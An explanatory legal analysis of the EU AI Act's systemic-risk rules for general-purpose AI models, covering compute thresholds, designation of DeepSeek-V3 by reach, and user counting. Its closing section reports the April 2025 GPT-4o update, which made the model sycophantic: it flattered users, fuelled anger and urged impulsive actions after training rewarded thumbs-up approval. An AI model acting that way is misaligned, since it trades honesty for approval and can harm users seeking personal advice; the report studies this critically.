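# Deployment reach and model affordances in the EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI

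## AI models and AI systems in EU law

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are working products such as chatbots or recruitment tools. These rules get stricter as the use gets riskier. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment and law enforcement, and leaves most other systems alone. Chapter V instead covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, and places duties on the companies that develop them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

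Providers of a small group of general-purpose AI models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this in plain language as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The harm a model can do depends partly on what happens after training: how many people use it, which tools it can use, how its developer releases it and which other AI systems it interacts with. The AI Act and its accompanying documents mention all of these factors, but in scattered places. Whether these mentions require a provider to assess how its model works inside products and among other models is a matter of interpretation, which starts from the Act's distinction between a model and a system.

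### A language model and its chatbot

A language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and predicts what should follow. It is of little use on its own. A chatbot adds a window to type in, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a web search. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk FAQ quotes recital 97 of the Act, under which models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems.

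Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and that companies can integrate into a variety of downstream systems. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The total number of operations used in training is called training compute. Because this test is only a proxy, a model above the compute threshold may turn out to be too narrow, and one below it may still be general enough.

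The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A company that trains a language model and runs its own chatbot on it is the provider of both. If a bank licenses the same model and offers customers a chatbot under the bank's name, the developer is still the model's provider, and the bank is the chatbot's provider, known as a "downstream provider". An employer that only buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market does not become the model's provider and does not have to check whether the model complies.

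The Act's provisions on systems also cover deployers (those who use a system in their work), importers and distributors, but Chapter V regulates only providers. If a risk arises from the way a bank has set up its chatbot, only the developer of the underlying model has a Chapter V duty to look at it.

The bank would rarely become the provider of the model by adapting it. The Commission's test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of data) uses far less.

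The Commission also defines a model broadly. All versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, are legally the same model, even if the provider sells them under new names. The Commission's reason is that nobody yet knows how to draw a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes.

"Placing on the market" is also a broad term. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a provider can place a model on the market by offering it for download, selling access through an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), or building it into an application. Even purely internal use counts if it is essential for a service to third parties or affects people's rights in the Union. So a company that offers its model only through its own chatbot is still the provider of a model.

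The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take in information from their environment and act on it, for instance by calling other software. The Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

### The duties of model providers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The consolidated text on the European Commission's page *Article 53* contains four main duties:

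- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

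Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four more duties, which the European Commission summarises. The provider must:

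- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess the systemic risks that the model's development, placing on the market or use could create at Union level, together with the sources of those risks, and mitigate them;
- track, document and report serious incidents, with possible corrective measures;
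- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess and mitigate, Article 55(1)(b), is the one most open to argument, since people mostly use a model through somebody's product.

### How a model comes to have systemic risk

According to the European Commission's page *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it.

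Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the compute level used as a proxy for identifying general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Because large training runs need planning, the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before pre-training starts.

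A provider can contest the classification with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but generally not by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission reasons that safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents that risk. The extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

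The Commission may designate a model that the presumption does not cover, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which go beyond compute. Until the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the model's provider does not have to notify the Commission and has no duties under Article 55.

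The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review", but the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still has that figure. Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). If the Commission raises the figure, more models will fall below it, and designation will matter more.

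### What the Code of Practice tells providers to do

Article 55 gives little detail about method. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright correspond to Article 53, and Safety and Security ("the Code" for short) corresponds to Article 55.

The Code directs providers to consider more than a model's capabilities. It uses three terms, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) gives an example for two of them.

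- A capability is what a model is able to do, such as writing a program that exploits a security flaw.
- A propensity is what a model tends to do. CSET's example is the tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present invented facts as true.
- An affordance is what a model's configuration and surroundings let it do. CSET's example is the degree of human oversight.

A model's affordances can change while the model stays the same. When a model is built into a chatbot that only displays text, a person has to copy out any program it writes and run it. No one has to do this if the same model is built into a tool that runs programs without asking.

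The Code's procedure starts with identifying risks. The provider studies the model's characteristics and the possible sources of risk, and lists what could go wrong. The list always includes four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how it could come about.

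Next it analyses each risk. It collects outside information from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases and expert interviews. It evaluates the model through benchmarks, red teaming (tests in which people play the attacker) and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. It then uses the scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. The analysis also draws on monitoring after release.

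The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing its estimates with measurable tiers that it set in advance, leaving a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. Letting providers set their own tiers is a weakness, because a reckless company could follow the procedure as faithfully as a cautious one. CSET sees some protection in setting the tiers in advance, because the provider cannot then quietly loosen them just before a launch.

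If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must mitigate it and then return to identifying risks. Mitigations include training the model to refuse certain requests and opening access in phases. The provider may proceed only when all the risks are acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a non-profit's paraphrase of the Code, the provider must complete the whole process before placing the model on the market. It must repeat the process if, among other things, the model's use or its integration into AI systems changes substantially.

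Providers submit two main documents to the AI Office. The Safety and Security Framework describes the provider's general method and its acceptance criteria. The Model Report explains how the provider applied that method to one model and why it judged the risks acceptable. According to CSET, providers have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

### Legal force, signatories and revisions

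The AI Act is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission's Guidelines of July 2025, which explain who has which duties as a model provider, are not legally binding, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. The article attaches a presumption of conformity to such standards, meaning that regulators will assume that a company which follows one complies with the Act. CSET overstates the Code's legal effect when it says that companies gain a "presumption of conformity" by signing. Providers who don't sign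 must show by other adequate means that they meet Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission assesses those means.

The main list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed as of late July 2026. The Safety and Security chapter matters for fewer companies than the list includes. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* put the number of companies with models above 10^25 at between 5 and 15 worldwide.

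Both documents are probably unchanged since July 2025, though the evidence is better for the Code. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm note, dates the publication of guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated exactly a year earlier, 18 July 2025. The note later gives a third date, 28 April 2026, for guidelines whose content, including the 10^23 proxy, matches the 2025 text. A misprint is the most likely explanation, but a revision in the summer of 2026 cannot strictly be ruled out.

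The Commission plans to consider formal updates to the Code at least every two years, so the first would be due around July 2027. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study from late October 2026, analyses Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The commitment had the same number in July 2025, which suggests that the Code had not been revised by October 2026, though a revision could have kept the numbering.

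### Timetable and enforcement

Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models.

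The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The Commission has not named the recipients.

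Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All versions from one pre-training run count as the same model, so a provider can release a version today under a new name and still have until August 2027 if the underlying model was on the market before the cut-off. The European Commission acknowledges this possibility and adds that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of its training.

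## Designating a popular model below the compute threshold

A model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations can still have millions of users, but its provider has no duties under Article 55 unless the Commission designates the model. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision, two of which concern how many businesses and people use the model.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test case. According to *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the company offered its models free in Europe, both for download and as an online app. DeepSeek also published enough about V3's training for outsiders to estimate the compute, which is rare. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that among the developers of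 recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute. The companies behind the most popular Western chatbots publish neither parameter counts nor the size of their training data, so outsiders cannot estimate their models' training compute with any confidence.

### How much compute DeepSeek-V3 took

Developers train language models on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each parameter in use takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training software works out how to correct it. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens.

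DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which complicates the parameter count because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters per token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. It also reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which allows a separate check on the training compute.

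| Method | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| All parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Chip time | 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 50% utilisation | 5.0 × 10^24 |

Whether DeepSeek-V3 is above or below the threshold depends on whether the calculation uses its active or total parameters. The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to count the operations that the training actually performed. For DeepSeek-V3, that means using the 37 billion active parameters, which gives about a third of the threshold. The guidelines also include a formula that uses total parameters and would put the model at six times the threshold, but the Commission offers it only for some "dense"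 models, which use every parameter on every token.

The estimate from chip time is less reliable in this case than the count from active parameters because it depends on a guess about utilisation. It assumes that an H800 has the same peak speed as the related H100, for which the Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second, and that the chips averaged half that speed, as in the Commission's examples. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, a low-precision number format in which such chips can work about twice as fast. With the higher peak speed and the same 50% utilisation, the estimate would rise to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

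Some of the compute used for distillation also counts toward the total. DeepSeek used this technique to give V3 part of its reasoning ability, training it on the output of one of the company's R1 models. Under the Guidelines, a provider can leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model, but it must include the compute used to generate any training examples that are not public, even those it later discarded. DeepSeek's table of training costs has no separate entry for this. But if the R1 model needed as much computation per token as V3, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens to raise the total to 10^25, six times as much text as V3's pre-training data.

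A model's total training compute can still grow after release. Later versions that DeepSeek develops from the same pre-training run count as the same model, and the European Commission expects providers to track compute throughout a model's life. A long series of heavily trained updates could bring a model over the threshold without a new pre-training run.

A low compute figure is also weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but they warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now also improve models with synthetic data and by letting them compute for longer while answering. DeepSeek-V3 raised the same concern at the Commission, whose spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that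 DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He added that the AI Office can designate models.

### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

Recital 111 describes designation as an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The Act doesn't weight the criteria, and only the one on business users has a numerical threshold. The Commission therefore has wide discretion, and a provider can't work out in advance whether its model will be designated.

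DeepSeek-V3 is very large by its total of 671 billion parameters, but looks more modest by the 37 billion active for each token. The parameter criterion does not specify which number matters. The total is probably the better indicator of how much a model can store, and the active number of how much computation goes into each answer.

The Commission may consider the quality or size of the training data. DeepSeek's training set of 14.8 trillion tokens is large, but its size does not distinguish an advanced model. One of the small models the Commission uses as examples in the Guidelines has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek calls its data "high-quality and diverse", but that is the company's own description.

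DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 33 times the compute that the Commission uses as its proxy for a general-purpose model, and about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Being below that threshold cannot count heavily against designation, because the power to designate exists for models that the presumption doesn't cover.

A model's **modalities** are the kinds of input and output it handles. DeepSeek-V3 reads and writes text, including code, but lacks the image and audio functions of some competitors. However, the Commission regards language as the modality that gives a model the widest range of capabilities, since a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

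Point (e) of Annex XIII groups together benchmarks, autonomy, scalability and tools. The benchmark case for designating DeepSeek-V3 was strong when it came out. DeepSeek reported scores of 88.5 on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It described the model's overall performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading closed models. It also reported that V3 trailed both on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

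A few exam scores chosen by the developer are weak evidence for a legal decision. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from a diverse set of benchmarks through principal components analysis, a statistical method that summarizes many test results in a few underlying scores. The Commission could then compare a model with the most advanced ones, and a single excellent result would matter less.

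Whether DeepSeek-V3 has high-impact capabilities depends on the date, because the most advanced models set the standard and the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve. In early 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was arguably close to that standard. As of October 2026, the original V3 has long been out of the leading group, as have the models DeepSeek compared it with. Later versions from the same pre-training run would come closer to the standard.

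Autonomy and tools are harder to assess for an open model. The AI Act Service Desk considers that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation, but DeepSeek-V3 is released as a set of weights, and its tools depend on the software around it. DeepSeek decides what its own app can do, while anyone who downloads the weights can connect them to a web browser or a program that runs code. The Commission would have to decide whether to consider only DeepSeek's products or also what other people have built. The model's scalability supports designation, because its mixture-of-experts design requires less computation for each answer, which makes it easier to run many copies.

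Point (f) covers the model's impact on the internal market due to its reach, and point (g) covers its number of registered end-users. There are no reliable public figures for how many people or businesses in the EU use DeepSeek-V3, so applying either criterion requires assumed numbers.

Together, the criteria made designation plausible in early 2025, when DeepSeek-V3 combined near-leading benchmark results with sudden popularity. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, called it "highly likely" at the time that the Commission would consider a mainstream app like DeepSeek for designation, regardless of its compute. A decision in late 2026 would have to rely much more on the model's reach.

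### What the 10,000-user presumption covers

Under point (f), the Commission must presume a high impact on the internal market once the provider has made the model available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union" (quoted in Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre).

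Reaching 10,000 business users does not create a presumption that a model has systemic risk or high-impact capabilities. The compute presumption is much stronger because it leads straight to classification and a duty to notify. A provider that signs up its 10,000th European business user doesn't have to notify anyone. Its model meets one of seven criteria, and nothing changes legally until the Commission has weighed the other criteria and made a decision.

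The phrase "made available" suggests that access is enough, so a firm that opens an account and never returns would seem to count. A multinational and a sole trader each count as one business user. The clause does not specify a period, such as a month or a year, so it is unclear whether former customers count.

Ten thousand is also low compared with the millions of users that Röttger and colleagues suggest a model should have before its reach is treated as relevant to systemic risk. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because the Annex counts businesses rather than people, but a model with 10,000 small firms as customers would meet the presumption and could still fall far short of millions of users.

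Annex XIII sets no threshold for registered end-users, but the Commission could add one. Article 52(4), as reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* page, allows it to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It could use the same power to define a business user or set a counting period.

### Whether reach alone is enough

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had 50,000 business customers in the EU and capabilities well below those of the leading models. The Act provides grounds both for and against designating it.

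The case for designation starts with Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, making impact an alternative to capabilities. Similarly, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Under recital 110, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach".

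The European Commission has taken this view too. In answers published while the Code was still in draft, the Commission said that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is software around a model that manages its memory, tools and sequence of steps). Its examples of designation criteria were the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A later version added evaluations of the model's capabilities and listed them first, which may show a shift in emphasis, but it still included the number of users.

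There is also a practical argument for acting on reach. Röttger and colleagues describe how a merely competent model could do large-scale harm. A chatbot influences which information its users see and how it is framed. One conversation has a tiny effect, but a bias that recurs in millions of conversations can shift what a society believes. Their examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever users bring it up, one that repeats gender stereotypes in creative writing, and one that misinforms people about climate change. None of these requires leading capabilities or harmful intent, and all of them can arise in ordinary use. The researchers concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so these harms are probably less severe than the ones people fear from the most capable models. But they consider the harms almost certain to be happening already.

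The case against designation rests on Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The definition then gives reach as one way in which such a risk can have a significant impact on the Union market. On this reading, a large user base can make a capability-related risk systemic, but it cannot replace high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 gives some support to this side as well, because it starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

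In the Guidelines, the European Commission relies on this definition to explain why a provider whose model is above the compute threshold can avoid classification by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission reasons that systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. If that reasoning is right, it seems to apply equally to a popular model below the threshold.

Designation on reach alone could also leave a provider required by Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks that, on the strict definition, its model cannot create. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code and found most of its obligations general enough to cover risks from reach. A Model Report, for example, could include tests for bias. But they also found that other measures, such as red teaming and protecting the model's weights, mainly suit dangerous capabilities, and that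 the drafters had deliberately narrowed the list of main risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider designated for its model's popularity could therefore follow much of the procedure, but the Code would lead it to consider weapons and cyberattacks before bias.

The strict definition has its own problem, because it makes the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) redundant, and courts are usually reluctant to read a law that way. The Guidelines also provide some evidence against it. Under them, the European Commission may designate a model under Annex XIII even after accepting a provider's arguments and releasing the model from classification. The Commission would normally have accepted those arguments because the model lacked high-impact capabilities, so it seems to think that such a model can still qualify. This evidence is not conclusive, since the model's capabilities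 may have improved in the meantime.

A reading between the two fits the texts best. "Equivalent" impact would mean that the model can do harm on a scale comparable to that expected from the most advanced models. A very large user base could then make up for somewhat weaker capabilities, provided that the Commission can name the harm and explain how wide use produces it. A weak model would not qualify as having systemic risk simply because 10,000 firms have accounts. This reading also fits the idea of an overall assessment and is close to Röttger and colleagues' proposal to use reach as one criterion among others. They leave open how far reach should count, since a criterion based on reach alone would burden more providers, strain the regulator's resources and draw it into political disputes about bias.

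Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. Until it does, a designation based only on the 10,000-user presumption would be open to serious challenge. A designation based on both reach and evidence of competitive capabilities would be much safer, and would have been possible for DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025.

### Counting the users

The Commission needs to measure reach, whatever legal weight it has. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, such as by typing into a chatbot or sending it documents. They exclude people who only encounter its output, such as readers of an AI-written article, because otherwise every major model would reach nearly every internet user. Even direct users are hard to count when a model is available through as many channels as DeepSeek-V3 is.

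| How someone uses the model | Who could count the users | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An app that requires an account | The app's operator | Few problems, as one account is usually one person |
| A chat page without registration | The page's operator | Internet addresses only roughly correspond to people |
| The developer's API | The developer | One customer may serve thousands of people |
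| A reseller's API or cloud service | The reseller | The developer may not know who the customers are |
| A product built on the model | The product's provider | Users often don't know which model they are using |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | A download does not show who uses the model, or whether anyone does |

Several of these groups do not fit the wording of Annex XIII well. People who use a chat page without an account are not "registered" end-users, so they do not fall under point (g). The Commission could perhaps consider them as part of the model's general impact on the market.

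It is harder to say whether resellers' customers count. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock offer other companies' models, and because DeepSeek's weights are open, anyone with enough hardware can host V3 and sell access. The Annex refers to registered business users but does not specify with whom they must be registered. In a hypothetical case, 4,000 European firms have accounts with DeepSeek, 7,000 buy access to V3 through resellers, and 500 do both. The presumption applies if resellers' customers count, because the total is then 10,500 different firms, but not if only DeepSeek's own 4,000 customers count. Firms that run the downloaded model on their own computers would add to the total, but no one has a record of them.

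Counting resellers' customers would better serve the criterion's purpose, because a model's impact on the market doesn't depend on whether businesses get it from the developer or a reseller. But the developer can't know the total. A developer that released its model's weights two years ago could meet the presumption without being able to find out.

Products built on the model worsen the undercount. If a company builds a customer-service chatbot on DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek sees one customer, even if a million people use the chatbot. Röttger and colleagues propose collecting figures from every company that makes a model available, whether through an API or a user interface. Each would report monthly how many users sent a given model more than a minimum number of requests, and the regulator would add up the reports. A minimum above one request would exclude people who tried the model once. Some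 people would be counted twice, for example because they use the same model through two services, but the researchers expect the effect on the totals to be negligible.

The study's proposal would need two thresholds. The first, probably in the thousands of users, would determine which companies have to report, and the authors expect that a few hundred would. The second, probably in the millions, would determine when a model's combined reach matters. Since nobody knows the current numbers, the authors suggest starting the reporting several months before setting the thresholds.

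The study expressly leaves open whether the Act allows such a reporting duty, and this is the proposal's weak point. Many of the companies that would have to report, such as resellers and chatbot makers, are not providers of the model, so Chapter V does not cover them. Without the duty, the Commission could ask DeepSeek for its own figures but would depend on voluntary cooperation or other laws for much of the remaining data.

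Public data are a poor substitute. Download counts on Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), search statistics and press coverage measure attention rather than how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys could cover the EU, but people generally know the name of a chatbot and not the model behind it. User counts under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, have a similar limit because they cover services rather than models.

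The Commission's broad definition of a model helps a little here. The study treats each dated version as a separate model, which would split a popular chatbot's user base each time its developer released an update. Under the Guidelines, all versions from one pre-training run are the same model, so their users are counted together.

### How designation works and how a provider can contest it

The Commission can act on its own initiative or on an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII and designates it under Article 52(4) if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

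The European Commission distinguishes designation under Article 52(4) from designation under Article 52(1), which is for providers that failed to notify it of a model with high-impact capabilities. Such a provider may face a fine, and its duties date back to when the model met the condition. Article 52(1) does not apply to DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek had no duty to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold. If the Commission designated V3 under Article 52(4), the duties would begin when it informed DeepSeek of the decision.

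The Guidelines do not describe a hearing before designation, but they do describe one before a provider's arguments against classification are rejected. The provider may see its file and comment on a draft of the decision, because Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a right to be heard. That right applies to any individual decision that would adversely affect someone, so DeepSeek could expect similar treatment before designation.

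After designation, a provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess the decision. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision", so it can't just repeat its earlier arguments. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to challenge it before the EU courts. If the Commission maintains the designation after a reassessment, the provider must wait another six months before its next request. The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers that the Commission has broad discretion in these matters and notes that a challenge does not suspend the provider's obligations.

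The provider of a popular model below the threshold could plausibly have new reasons against its designation fairly soon. Users may move to a competitor, which would weaken a designation based on reach. The best models may also improve while this model's capabilities stay the same, which would weaken a designation based on capabilities. New safeguards would probably help the provider no more than they help one contesting the compute presumption.

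The original DeepSeek-V3 was available in Europe before August 2025, so it also falls under the transitional rule for older models, which makes no exception for designated ones. Designation normally takes effect immediately, but designating V3 in late 2026 would probably have little enforceable effect until August 2027.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's main pages on classification don't include such a list or name any designated model. This is only moderate evidence that the Commission has not designated any, because the Guidelines date from July 2025 and a decision could appear elsewhere. Some unofficial websites present particular models as designated, but their claims are not evidence without a Commission decision or list.

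## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and propagation across the value chain

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) weighs against designating a popular model for its reach alone. It ends by requiring something that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the update had made the model excessively agreeable. The episode is a good test of what the requirement means because a single fault reached users around the world through one company's app.

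### The update and its withdrawal

This fault is commonly called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by flattering people instead of giving better answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

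OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users may therefore have had the faulty version for almost five days, with the changed system prompt in place only towards the end.

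*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, which covers the whole service worldwide. Neither of the company's accounts includes the number of people who used the updated model or how many of them were in the EU.

The first account attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the second explains the mechanism. After pre-training, OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had held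 sycophancy in check.

OpenAI tested the update before release, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and this failure did not involve misuse. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions, and these users seemed to like the update. But the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the new reward signal, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later described this as the wrong call.

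The Act's duties for model providers did not yet apply in April 2025, and the transitional rule for older models would have given OpenAI until August 2027 to comply. The episode therefore can't show a breach of Article 55, though it can still be used to test the definition.

### Applying the definition

Article 3(65) sets four conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact must be due either to the models' reach or to negative effects, whether actual or reasonably foreseeable, on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general. Finally, the risk must be able to propagate at scale across the value chain.

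GPT-4o plausibly had high-impact capabilities, since DeepSeek was still using it as a comparison point for leading models in December 2024. It is harder to argue that sycophancy is *specific* to such capabilities. The update mainly changed what the model tended to do, which the Code calls a propensity, and a much weaker model can also flatter people. If a risk is specific only when it could not exist without leading capabilities, the risk from the GPT-4o update does not qualify.

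The case for calling the update a systemic risk is weakest on whether the risk was specific to the model's capabilities. On a looser reading it was, because a flattering chatbot does little damage if nobody trusts it, and people are more likely to confide in one that converses well. OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. On this reading, the model's capabilities made its flattery a health risk rather than just an irritation. But almost any fault in a leading model would then be specific to its capabilities, so the requirement would exclude very little.

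The condition about market impact must cover more than prices and competition, because the definition treats damage to health or society as a possible cause of market impact. Sycophantic answers could therefore meet the condition even though there is no evidence that they disrupted trade in the EU. The reach alternative is easier to satisfy, since a service with 500 million weekly users almost certainly has many millions in the EU.

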